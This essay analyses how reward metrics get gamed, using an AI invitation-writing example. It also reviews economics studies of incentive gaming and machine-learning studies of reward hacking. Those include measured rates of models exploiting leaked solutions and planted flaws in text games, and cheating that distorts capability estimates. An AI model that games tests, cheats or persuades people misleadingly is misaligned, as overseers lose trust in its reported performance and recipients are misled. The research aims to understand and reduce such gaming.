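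A stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others, which economists call effort substitution. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, note the often-discussed consequence that an employer may have to weaken the rewards for every task, including the ones she can measure easily. They also describe how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* rankings, which used a published weighted average of reputation (40%), selectivity (25%), graduates' job placement (20%) and faculty resources (15%). Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Schools could game the ranking despite its four components because they could look for the ones that were easy to raise.

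A single outcome has no components to trade off, but the system can still choose how to produce it. If the budget is fixed and a unit of matching uses as much of it as a unit of misleading wording, the system puts everything into matching when k is below 1 and everything into misleading wording when k is above 1. Under the averaged proxies, it puts everything into volume, which is worth nothing. So acceptances are clearly the better metric below k = 1 and clearly the worse one above it. Because this change is abrupt, a small improvement in the system's ability to mislead could turn a good metric into a harmful one.

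### Hiding the weights

A system that does not know the weights cannot simply pick the easiest component. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. In their model, a worker has two tasks and only he knows which is easier for him. The employer wants a balance of both. With known linear weights, she cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a menu of contracts. So she commits to a coin toss between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and the worker chooses his efforts before he learns the result.

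The coin toss works only if the system is risk-averse. Suppose the system has 12 units of computing, each point on the sent count takes 1 unit, each point on the answered count takes 1.2, and the coin decides which count becomes the score. If the system only sends messages, it scores either 12 or 0, an average of 6. If it earns equal points on both counts, it scores about 5.5 either way. A risk-averse system takes the certain 5.5, but one that maximises its average score only sends messages, as it would if the organiser had announced equal weights.

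Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than any opaque one if the worker's risk aversion is too weak to make him work on both tasks. This is a serious limitation for software, because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward and is therefore indifferent to risk. A designer could build in some caution by using the square root of the score as the reward. The certain 5.5 is then worth about 2.3, and the gamble only 1.7 on average. But if she can change the reward this way, she hardly needs a coin, because she could reward the lower of the two counts directly.

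A trick that raises both counts, such as the false mention of investors, benefits even a very cautious system whichever way the coin lands.

### Several independent measures

Chaigneau and Sahuguet, in *Executive compensation with environmental and social performance*, defend averaging without relying on risk aversion. In their model, a company's board pays a manager partly on outside ratings of the company's social and environmental record. The manager is indifferent to risk and knows where a rating is biased, meaning easier or harder to improve than the real record, so he invests too much where the rating is easy to raise. Adding ratings from more agencies reduces this distortion if the ratings' biases are independent and equally large on average. Chaigneau and Sahuguet conclude that disagreement between agencies, which critics often treat as a defect, can be useful when it comes from different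 methods.

Baker's model gives an idea of how much averaging could help. Suppose a system has many possible actions, whose effects on true value form a vector f and whose effects on a given measure form a vector g. Each measure's g equals f plus an error vector, which is as long as f and at right angles both to f and to the other measures' errors. A single outcome with this much distortion would preserve half of the attainable value, while an average of five such measures would preserve five-sixths.

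The organiser's counts don't meet this condition, because their errors are correlated. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also show that an extra measure can make matters worse if it is of low quality and closely correlated with the first. In their model, this is because investors react to the extra rating, which moves the share price, and the manager's pay also depends on the share price. The organiser has no share price to consider and could give a bad count a weight of zero if she knew it was bad, but a plain average includes it regardless.

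Gaming in this model also requires the manager to know the biases when he decides. If he does not, the board can always obtain the ideal result. This offers little reassurance about language models, because training can exploit a bias that the language model cannot identify.

Another remedy is to keep the metric but change who does the work. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, argues that firms do best when they hire managers who care more than usual about whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then offer strong rewards for what it measures well, because the manager's own preferences keep him from neglecting the rest. For the organiser, this would mean starting with a model that already tends to write honest invitations and then rewarding acceptances. The analogy is imperfect because training on acceptances changes the model itself, while a bonus need not change what a manager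 cares about.

### Rare outcomes and lucky winners

Acceptances are also rare, so a count of them contains a lot of luck even without gaming. Suppose the association borrows a much larger mailing list and tries 20 message templates on 200 people each, and every template has the same true acceptance rate of 5%. The expected count for each is 10 acceptances, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. On average, the best of the 20 will show a rate of about 7.9% by the normal approximation, or 8.1% by an exact binomial calculation. That template would appear to beat the expected rate by more than half, even though it is no better than the others.

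The winner's lucky margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To cut it from about 3 percentage points to half a point, she would need about 6,600 people per template, or more than 130,000 invitations in total. Rare acceptances also slow training. If a model writes eight drafts and each goes to one person, there is a 66% chance that nobody accepts. All eight drafts then get a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing about which was best.

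A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but also makes it easier to find a misleading message that works. Suppose one of the 20 templates is misleading and has a true acceptance rate of 7%. With 200 people per template, it would lose to a lucky honest template more often than not, but with 6,600 it would win almost every time. Noise in a rare outcome therefore limits gaming somewhat, though it limits honest improvement in the same way.

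Detecting a given proportional change takes far fewer people when the event is common than when it is rare. The organiser would need about 31,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptances from 5% to 5.5% at the usual 5% significance level. If half of all recipients open their messages, detecting the same proportional rise in opens, from 50% to 55%, would take about 1,600 per version.

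### Why online experimenters accept proxies

Technology companies face this problem when they run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users see different versions of a product. The result they care about may take months to appear and may barely move during a test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, judge a proxy by how closely its measured effect in a test correlates with the true effect on the long-term outcome. They show that

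quality = ρ/√(1 + N/S).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, N is the variance of the measurement noise, and S is the variance of the proxy's true effect across experiments. Since N is inversely proportional to the number of users, the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

Suppose that in a small test, acceptances have ρ = 0.9 and a noise ratio N/S of 20, while opens have ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 1. Acceptances then have a quality of 0.20 and opens 0.35. With a hundred times as many people, acceptances have a quality of 0.82 and opens 0.50. On this measure, an organiser with a short mailing list could reasonably prefer opens, although they are less closely related to what she wants.

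Tripuraneni and colleagues tested weighted averages of three proxies on 307 past experiments from a large recommendation system. One proxy rarely gave a significant result but agreed fairly well with the long-term outcome when it did, and its quality score was 0.174. The most sensitive proxy agreed less well but scored 0.258. Their weighted average, which they adjusted to the size of each experiment, scored 0.302. Unlike the organiser's plain average, their method also avoids giving heavy weight to two proxies that closely duplicate each other.

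Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared a weighted proxy with the outcome itself, the number of daily active users. They built the proxy from about 300 experiments on a recommendation system and evaluated it on more than 500 later ones. The proxy gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term user count. Among the experiments with a significant long-term effect on users, the proxy detected 72% and the short-term count about 40%. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, and in other analyses it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments.

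This is good evidence for averaging when people want to detect whether a change helped. But both papers assume that the effects of new experiments come from the same distribution as those of past ones, which may not hold once a system searches for whatever raises the proxy. Still, optimising a proxy sometimes works. Zito and colleagues report that their company fed some of the signals they had found directly into its machine-learning systems, and that several resulting launches improved users' long-term experience.

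They recommend trying a larger or longer experiment before turning to a proxy, since that keeps the outcome itself as the target. They advise teams that do use a proxy to withhold all the changes chosen with it from a group of users and compare that group with everyone else over the long term. Their company recalculates the weights every five or six months.

Zito and colleagues compared one outcome with an averaged proxy, but only as detectors, and they treated long-term user numbers as the truth, so their results cannot show which is easier to game. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same mailing list, rewarding one for acceptances and the other for the averaged score. A judge who had not seen the invitations would then rate how well the workshop suited each guest. The test should also vary how much a false claim can raise acceptances, because the answer depends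 on this in Baker's model. The flip at k = 0.65 is only an inference from that model with invented numbers.

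## How a verified outcome can still be inflated

A system can raise its count of acceptances in ways that do the organiser little good, even when everything it writes is true, no recipient is misled and the record is accurate. It can collect acceptances that commit nobody to anything, invite only people who would have come anyway, or report the total on the day when it is highest. Most of the evidence on the first method comes from machine learning, while economists have studied the other two in job-placement programmes.

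### Passing a check without doing the work

Suppose an invitation truthfully says that a place is free and that guests can cancel at any time. Some people will accept just to keep the option open. The mail server records the same "yes" for them as for people who plan to attend. If 60 people accept and 25 turn up, the metric is still 60.

A single score can give quite different behaviours the same reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues include this point in their proxy compression hypothesis, which describes a score as keeping only some of the information about the features that make a piece of work valuable. A pass/fail check is an extreme case because it sorts all work into two classes, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the right answer can both pass.

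The hypothesis combines this loss of information with two other effects. Optimisation favours the easiest way to pass evaluation, and fabricating an argument is often easier than proving a theorem. The system and its evaluator also adapt to each other during training, and as a result the evaluator can keep missing the same kinds of error.

A small calculation shows how the first of these forces could work. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on a share p of its attempts and does the work properly on the rest. The shortcut passes 90% of the time and proper work passes 50% of the time. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average training step strengthens the shortcut in proportion to

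p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.5).

The push towards the shortcut is about 0.004 when the model takes it once in a hundred attempts, and 0.1, or 25 times as much, when the model takes it half the time. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly. On a harder task, where proper work passes only 10% of the time, the push is twice as strong.

Wang, Tian and colleagues propose their hypothesis to organise known failures and do not test it with their own experiment. Every practical score discards some information, so the hypothesis alone can't predict which scores will fail first or how badly.

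In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cheat when given the chance. They planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a leaked solution or a flaw in the game's code, and wrote software that detects whether a model has used one. They tested 12 models on 21 games, played in runs of three, and counted a run as hacked if the model used a planted opportunity at least once. Averaged over four kinds of opportunity, the hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

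A model's average poorly predicts what it will do in a particular setting. GPT-5.4 never opened a leaked solution, but it exploited planted flaws in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with them in only 5.7%.

In smaller experiments with five models, the hack rate rose with task difficulty for most models and games. This fits the calculation above, although the experiments involved no training. Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. When models played a series of word games and remembered the earlier ones, those that cheated once almost always cheated again.

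These rates do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the opportunities to cheat. The software also counts opening a leaked solution as a hack, even if the model doesn't use it, but it can't detect cheating through opportunities the researchers didn't plant.

Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a hacked attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding hacked attempts can also bias the estimate, because if models cheat more on hard tasks, the remaining attempts are easier than average.

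### Adding checks to the final answer

One response is to check more than the final answer. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small language models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Their reward gives one point for a correct answer in the right format, then subtracts one penalty if the model states its answer without any reasoning and another if it puts its reasoning outside the part of the response reserved for it. The table shows the share of responses with either behaviour, for models trained with and without the penalties.

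| Model | Test questions | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same exam | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Other health questions | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Same exam | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Other health questions | 32% | 36% |

The penalties reduced violations in three of the four comparisons, but each test used only 200 questions, and Llama became slightly worse on unfamiliar questions. Tarek and Beheshti report the two behaviours separately for one set of tests. Misplaced reasoning fell from 13% of responses to 2%, while answers without reasoning fell from 1% or less to zero. Nearly all of that improvement was therefore in formatting, which doesn't show whether an explanation is sound or made up.

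The researchers measured violations with the same detectors used to set the penalties, a word count and a comparison with stock phrases that give away an answer. The lower rates show that the detectors found fewer violations, but they don't show that the reasoning was genuine. In a survey, 15 people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to the original model's by more than five to one. This is encouraging, but the original model had received no extra training, so the survey can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the training.

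A penalty may also leave much of the original incentive in place. The penalty for a missing explanation is 0.5 times the detector's similarity score. If that score is 0.8 and a correct answer earns a full point before the penalty, an unexplained correct answer still earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer earns nothing.

The organiser could count a guest only if he accepts and turns up. This would exclude people who accepted just to keep their options open. She still wouldn't know whether the workshop suited anybody, and a system could score well by inviting people who never miss an event.

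### Choosing easy cases

The best-documented example of such selection is a US training programme run under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. More than 600 local centres trained disadvantaged people, and the states gave centres extra money for good results. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, report that in 1987 the average award was worth about 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest 57%. One of the main measures was the employment rate at termination, the share of people leaving the programme in a given year who had a job on the day they officially left.

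Congress wanted the programme to raise people's earnings and employment, and measuring its effect requires an estimate of how they would have fared without it. Such estimates were too expensive to produce routinely, so the government measured employment itself instead. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of finding a job without training and an 85% chance with it, while another has a 20% chance without training and a 50% chance with it. The programme would score better by training the first applicant, although training would raise the second applicant's chance of finding a job by six times as much.

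Economists call it cream skimming when a training centre selects people for their likely results instead of their likely gains. The harm depends on who gains most from the training. If training adds the same amount to everybody's earnings at the same cost, choosing the people with the best prospects wastes nothing, although it may be unfair to the rest.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, examined this with data from an experiment at 16 centres, which randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group with access to training or a group barred from it for 18 months. Because nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, the researchers assumed that people would keep the same earnings rank either way, and compared the two groups percentile by percentile.

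Among women, training did not raise earnings over the 18 months up to the 20th percentile, and raised them by a roughly constant amount from there to the 90th. A centre that preferred women with better prospects would therefore have lost little over most of the range. It would have lost more by concentrating on the bottom fifth. The results for men were similar, though less regular. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream skimming caused only modest gains or losses in efficiency, so the case against it has to rest on fairness.

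Their assumption about ranks matters a good deal because, if training moves some people far up the ranking and others far down, the percentile comparison can hide large individual gains and losses. The researchers also compared groups defined by schooling, work history and welfare receipt, a comparison that does not require the assumption. They found few statistically significant differences in gains, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out substantial ones.

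It's less clear how much cream skimming the centres did. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, whose work Heckman and colleagues review, estimated that Tennessee's placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had joined at random. But people also decide for themselves whether to apply, and many eligible people with steady, low-paid jobs never took part. In Corpus Christi, Texas, Heckman, Smith and Taber found that caseworkers favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects, even though this made it harder to meet the targets. The caseworkers apparently put helping the neediest applicants before the metric. A model trained only on acceptances would not have such a preference unless its earlier training had given it one.

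The government tried to remove the advantage of easy cases by using a statistical model to adjust each centre's target for local unemployment and the mix of participants. In 1987, a centre with ten percentage points more welfare recipients than average had an employment target about 2.8 points lower. This was fairer than a single target, but it left room for selection within each group. A centre could enrol the welfare recipients most likely to find work, which would lower its target while keeping its results high.

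The Tennessee data fit this pattern. Participants were more likely than other eligible people to receive welfare, but participants on welfare were much less likely to have dropped out of high school than other eligible people on welfare. Self-selection could have produced the same difference.

Selection can also happen in medicine. A later book with the same title, *The Performance of Performance Standards* (edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), includes a review of research on how people respond to performance measures, including work by Dranove and colleagues on published report cards for American health care providers. After the report cards appeared, providers treated less severely ill patients, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the overall effect was harmful.

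### Totals and rates

Acceptances can be measured as a rate or a total, and each rewards a different kind of selection. Suppose the organiser's list of 100 people includes ten regulars who would come to the workshop without an invitation. When the system invites the whole list, as in the original honest campaign, 35 people accept, including 30 whom the workshop suits. The system could raise the rate from 35% to 90% by inviting only the regulars, nine of whom accept. It could raise the total from 35 to 62 by inviting the whole list and 900 strangers, of whom 27 accept, though the workshop suits only seven of those 27.

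The last column of the table leaves out the nine regulars because the invitation made no difference to them. Each suited guest still counts as +1 and each unsuited guest as −1.

| Who gets an invitation | Acceptances | Acceptance rate | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten regulars | 9 | 90% | 0 |
| The whole list | 35 | 35% | 16 |
| The list and 900 strangers | 62 | 6.2% | 3 |

A system writes to the strangers if it is scored on the total, and only to the regulars if it is scored on the rate. The best plan ranks second on both measures. Every invitation in the example is honest, so a check for false claims would find nothing.

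JTPA awards depended mainly on rates and averages. Courty and Marschke point out that a centre interested only in its score would have enrolled just the most promising applicant. More realistically, a centre with few promising applicants nearby had a reason to leave part of its budget unspent. Mississippi tried to prevent this by reserving part of its award money for centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

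For a time, another measure created the opposite incentive. It divided a centre's spending by the number of people who left with jobs, so a centre could do well by training many people cheaply. Suppose a centre has $100,000 to spend. If it trains 20 people at $5,000 each and 16 find jobs, its employment rate is 80% and each job costs $6,250. If it trains 50 people at $2,000 each and 25 find jobs, its employment rate is only 50%, but each job costs $4,000. When a centre is scored on both measures, changing the size of its intake to improve one risks worsening the other.

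Officials came to believe that the cost measure discouraged longer training, and after 1992 the government barred states from using it. Marschke found, according to the book edited by Heckman and colleagues, that centres then offered more classroom vocational training, which was expensive and produced the smallest earnings gains of the main kinds of training. The cost measure had apparently done some good by discouraging such training, though it may still have encouraged centres to cut corners.

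The organiser can avoid much of the problem by always dividing acceptances from her list by all 100 people on it. Inviting only the regulars then scores 9%, and inviting everyone scores 35%. Writing to strangers adds nothing to the score, because they are not on the list. With the denominator fixed, the total and the rate rank every plan in the same order. The measure still includes regulars who would have come anyway, and it counts unsuited guests the same as suited ones.

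### Choosing when to measure

JTPA centres could also choose when to report a result. After a person's training ended, the centre had 90 days to report whether she had a job. If she had one on the last day of training, the centre could report it immediately. If not, it could wait until the day she found work, or until day 90 if she found none.

Courty and Marschke summarise their earlier research on this practice in their chapter of the book edited by Heckman and colleagues. The overall employment rate was 47.0% on the day training ended, and choosing the date raised it to 58.3%. The 11.3-point increase corresponds to about a fifth of the people who had no job when training ended.

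These people did find work, so the reports were true. But about a quarter of those who had a job on their reporting date were no longer in it three months later. Reporting everyone on day 90 would have shown some of these losses, but the flexible date let centres report people while they still had the job.

The end of the financial year gave centres a further choice, because awards depended on reaching a target. Suppose a centre must show that at least 60% of the people it reports have jobs. It has already reported 100 people, and another ten have finished training but are still without work. If E of the first 100 have jobs, the centre can add n unemployed people and still reach the target as long as

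E/(100 + n) ≥ 0.6.

If E is 70, the centre can report all ten, because 70/110 is about 64%. If E is 63, it can report only five this year and will hold back the other five. If E is 55, it has already missed the target, so it loses nothing by reporting all ten now, and they won't count against next year's rate. Courty and Marschke found that centres doing very well or very badly reported unemployed people sooner at the end of the year, as this reasoning predicts.

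Changing a reporting date can do more than inflate a score. Courty and Marschke distinguish accounting manipulation, which only raises a score, from a narrower sense of gaming, in which the manipulation also wastes resources or harms the organisation's goal. A funder who knows that every centre inflates its rate by 11 points can subtract 11 points, but wasted training time is harder to recover.

Their 2004 paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that gaming had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. Earnings gains were smaller at centres that manipulated dates more. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their financial year, and people who received training in June gained less. Courty and Marschke infer that staff moved time and effort away from training as the year ended. The inference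 is reasonable, though badly run centres might both manipulate dates and train people poorly for other reasons.

If guests can cancel, the number of accepted places will rise and fall during the week, and a system that can choose when to count will report the peak. The organiser can prevent this by choosing the time herself in advance, for example by deciding to count the people in the room at ten o'clock on Saturday.

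But a fixed date can create a new target. JTPA later measured results 13 weeks after people left the programme instead of on the day they left. There is some evidence that centres then offered short-term help, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the measurement date. This help may have been useful, but it took resources away from training that could have had a longer-lasting effect.

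### Whether later results are better guides

JTPA provides surprisingly weak evidence that measuring outcomes later brings the metric closer to the programme's purpose. Heckman and colleagues divided the people in the experiment into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre. For each group, they estimated how much the programme had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They then tested whether groups with better short-term results had also gained more from the programme.

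Many of the relationships between short-term results and earnings gains were negative, meaning that groups with better short-term results had gained less. The positive relationships were usually weak. In one comparison, the average wage on leaving explained only about 3% of the variation in 18-month earnings gains. Measuring results three months later usually made the relationship weaker still. The main exception was employment after three months among men, which had a positive and marginally significant relationship with earnings gains over 30 months.

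One possible reason is that training can encourage people to continue their education. They then earn less for a while and more later, so a successful programme may look unsuccessful in its first months. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, and noise alone could hide a moderate relationship. But the five other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed ranged from mixed to clearly negative. The most favourable was of a programme that trained people for a single occupation.

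A measure that predicts gains poorly can still improve behaviour. Marschke found that the move to measuring outcomes after three months appeared to encourage centres to offer more intensive training, the kind that raises long-term earnings. His finding is compatible with the weak correlations, because they compare different groups of people, while an incentive works by changing what centres do.

Stronger incentives for job placements don't necessarily produce lasting jobs. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch job-placement contracts that moved to full payment by result, and found that placements rose but the jobs did not last longer. The book edited by Heckman and colleagues describes a similar pattern in a British trial at Jobcentre Plus, a public employment agency, where teams received bonuses for meeting five targets. Burgess and colleagues found an effect on the number of placements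 but little effect on the quality measures, which were less precise.

### A test for gaming

Most of these studies relied on detailed knowledge of how a particular measure could be manipulated. Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a test that does not require this knowledge. The researcher estimates the correlation between a metric and the true goal before and after people are rewarded for the metric. If the correlation falls, the researcher infers that people have started to game the metric.

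People have little reason to manipulate a number that does not affect them. Suppose that before centres are rewarded for a metric, it equals their true performance (variance 1) plus noise (variance 0.5). The correlation between the metric and true performance is 1/√1.5, about 0.82. Once the reward begins, centres also inflate the metric by different amounts. If this inflation is unrelated to their true performance and has a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 1/√2.5, about 0.63.

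Courty and Marschke applied the test to JTPA's introduction of follow-up measures and found some evidence that the correlation fell. The result supports the more specific evidence about reporting dates, but it can't show what the centres did or how much harm resulted.

The test can also miss gaming. If every centre inflates its metric by 11 points, the correlation doesn't change. The researcher would need to look at the average gap between the metric and the goal, which requires measuring both on the same scale.

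The correlation can also fall without any gaming. Suppose the reward leads the weakest centres to improve, so that the variance of true performance falls from 1 to 0.25 while the noise stays the same. The correlation then drops from 0.82 to 0.58. A researcher should therefore check whether the spread of true performance has changed before treating a lower correlation as evidence of gaming.

The organiser could use the test if she started collecting data before rewarding the system. For each batch of invitations, both before and after the reward began, she would record the number of acceptances and later phone enough guests to judge how well the workshop suited them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.82 to 0.63 at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 100 batches in each period. One Saturday workshop could not supply nearly that many, but a company that sends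 invitations every day could.

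## How far messages can move another person's decision

A system can game its acceptance metric without changing recipients' beliefs, by inviting only regulars or counting acceptances on the best day of the week. It can also send invitations that change what recipients believe about the workshop, and their answers depend largely on those beliefs. How much it can gain this way depends on what recipients know about the system and which of its claims they can check.

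### The path through the recipient's belief

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, read incentives off a drawing called a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as a recipient's belief. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first may affect the second. For a system that earns its reward from acceptances, the arrows form one chain:

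invitation → belief that the workshop suits her → acceptance → reward.

For a count of messages sent, two chains start from the invitation:

invitation → number of messages sent → reward

invitation → belief that the workshop suits her → acceptance.

The chain through belief now stops at acceptance, because acceptances don't affect this reward.

Suppose the system sends its usual invitation, but the recipient ends up with the belief that a different invitation would have given her. If this would change the expected reward under every policy that is optimal for the system, then the system has an instrumental control incentive on her belief. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path, one whose arrows all point forwards, runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Rewarding acceptances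 therefore creates an incentive that rewarding only the number of messages sent does not. A system rewarded for volume might still send a misleading invitation out of habit, but misleading the recipient would not increase its reward.

Opens and replies have the same problem, because a flattering subject line or a false mention of investors raises them by changing what a recipient believes. The organiser's averaged score includes both counts, so changing recipients' beliefs can raise it too, even if the counts have a weight of only 1%.

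The example recommender in Everitt and colleagues' paper has the same structure. Posts influence a user's opinions, and both influence what the user clicks on. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender may gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The designers could remove the incentive to influence opinions by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

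The path has to start at the system's decision. More people would accept if the workshop suited more of them, but an invitation can't change what kind of accounts a shopkeeper keeps. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, suitability has positive value of control because the system would benefit from setting it, but there is no instrumental control incentive because the system can't influence it.

Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that at least one model with the same arrows contains it, since an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a diagram can rule such incentives out but cannot establish that they exist. A diagram also doesn't measure their strength.

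The criterion doesn't separate honest from misleading messages either. Even if the organiser could reward the system for actual help, an invitation would help a shopkeeper only by leading her to believe, correctly, that she should come, so the path would still run through her belief. Comparing metrics therefore requires estimating how far messages can move decisions, and in which direction.

### Recipients who know the policy

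*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how far messages can move another person's decision. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses how to investigate, for instance which tests to order, and must report the full result. Even though the judge knows all this, the prosecutor can get her to convict 60% of defendants.

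The same numbers can be applied to invitations. Suppose the workshop suits 30 of the 100 people on a new list. The system can tell which ones, but recipients know only the 30% figure, and they accept if they think the workshop is at least 50% likely to suit them. Without further information, they all decline. If the system recommends the workshop only to the 30 it suits, and recipients know this, then 30 accept.

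Now suppose the system also recommends the workshop to 30 of the 70 people it doesn't suit, chosen at random, and recipients know this too. The system then makes 60 recommendations, 30 of them to people the workshop suits. Each recipient correctly concludes that the workshop is 50% likely to suit her, so she accepts.

No policy can do better than 60% acceptance with these recipients. Beliefs must average 30% across the list, because rational people's beliefs are right on average. If a share q of recipients accept, each with a belief of at least 50%, they contribute at least 0.5q to that average. So 0.5q can't exceed 0.3, and q can't exceed 0.6.

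In the table, suited guests again count as +1 and unsuited guests as −1.

| The system recommends to | Recipients | Acceptances | Unsuited guests | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited people only | Know the policy | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Suited people and 3/7 of the rest | Know the policy | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Everyone | Know the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | Believe every recommendation | 100 | 70 | −40 |

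Moving from 30 to 60 acceptances doubles the metric but leaves recipients as a group no better off than if they had received no information. A check for false statements would find nothing wrong, because recipients understand correctly what each recommendation means. The system gains the extra acceptances by making its recommendations less informative. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under such policies, people who decline can typically be certain that they are right to, while people who accept are indifferent between accepting and declining.

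The maximum share of recipients the system can get to accept depends on how cautious they are. If they accept only when the probability of a useful Saturday is at least t, the maximum is 0.3/t. Someone who would lose twice as much from a wasted Saturday as she would gain from a useful one should require a probability of two-thirds. With that threshold, the system can get at most 45 acceptances per 100 recipients, a third of them from unsuited people.

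The ceiling also depends on how well the system can predict who will benefit. Suppose it can only sort the list into 40 people with a 60% chance of being suited and 60 people with a 10% chance. If it reports these groups honestly, the 40 accept. Adding ten people from the second group to the 40 brings the average chance down to 50%, so the ceiling is 50 acceptances instead of 60.

The result also depends on two smaller assumptions. The first is that recipients exactly on the threshold accept. If they decline, the system can recommend the workshop to 29 unsuited people instead of 30, and it loses only one acceptance. The second is that the system knows the share of suited people, and a mistake about this is more serious. If recipients know that the workshop suits only 25% of people, but the system still recommends it to 3/7 of the unsuited people, a recommendation implies a chance of about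 44% that the workshop suits the recipient. This is below the threshold, so everyone declines. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor with this problem, who doesn't know the share of guilty defendants although the judge does.

### Whether recipients can know the policy

The 60% result holds only if the system keeps to its policy. When it detects that a shopkeeper is unsuited to the workshop, it would do better by recommending the workshop to her with certainty than with a probability of 3/7. But if it always did so, a recommendation would carry no information. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows more generally that when a sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are, the power to commit is valuable if and only if a committed sender would benefit from randomising, exceptional cases aside.

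Some institutions supply this power to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds school grades, where employers know a school's grading policy even if they know nothing else about a student. He also cites work on reputation, which can replace a formal commitment when one sender deals with many recipients in turn. The association could get a similar effect by publishing a quiz with fixed rules that recommends the workshop to every suited owner and to 3/7 of the others.

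A recipient is unlikely to work out the system's policy from her own experience. Under the 3/7 policy, half of the events she accepts will suit her. If the system recommends every event to everybody and she believes it, 30% will suit her. She would need to attend nearly 50 events to have an 80% chance of telling these rates apart at the 5% significance level. She could find out much sooner from pooled reviews or a published audit.

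The sender doesn't have to be fully committed to its announced policy. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a policy that holds only with some probability. Otherwise the sender picks the message, and the recipient doesn't know which has happened. Suppose the policy governs 80% of invitations, and the system sends a recommendation to everyone in the other 20%. It can compensate by announcing a policy of recommending to only 2/7 of unsuited people. Overall, 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7 of unsuited people still get a recommendation, and acceptances stay at 60.

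This keeps acceptances at 60 despite some loss of credibility, as long as the policy governs at least 4/7 of invitations, or about 57%. Below that share, even a perfectly honest policy for the invitations it governs can't keep recipients' beliefs at 50%, and acceptances fall to zero.

### Messages that cost nothing to send

Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender can send any message without penalty, nobody can verify the messages, and the sender can't commit to a policy. If the sender also wants acceptance whatever the facts are, rational recipients should ignore the messages. Since beliefs average 30%, at least one message the system sends must leave recipients with a belief of 30% or lower, and they decline. If another message led recipients to accept, the system would send that one to everybody. Belief after that message would then be 30% and recipients would decline,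 so no message can bring acceptances.

People the workshop suits lose out too. Honest recommendations could have filled 30 seats, but a recipient who knows that the system earns a reward for every acceptance has no reason to believe its recommendation. In this model, rewarding acceptances could therefore reduce them. If recipients instead started out believing that the workshop suited 60% of the list, they would all accept without persuasion, and the lack of credible information would not reduce acceptances.

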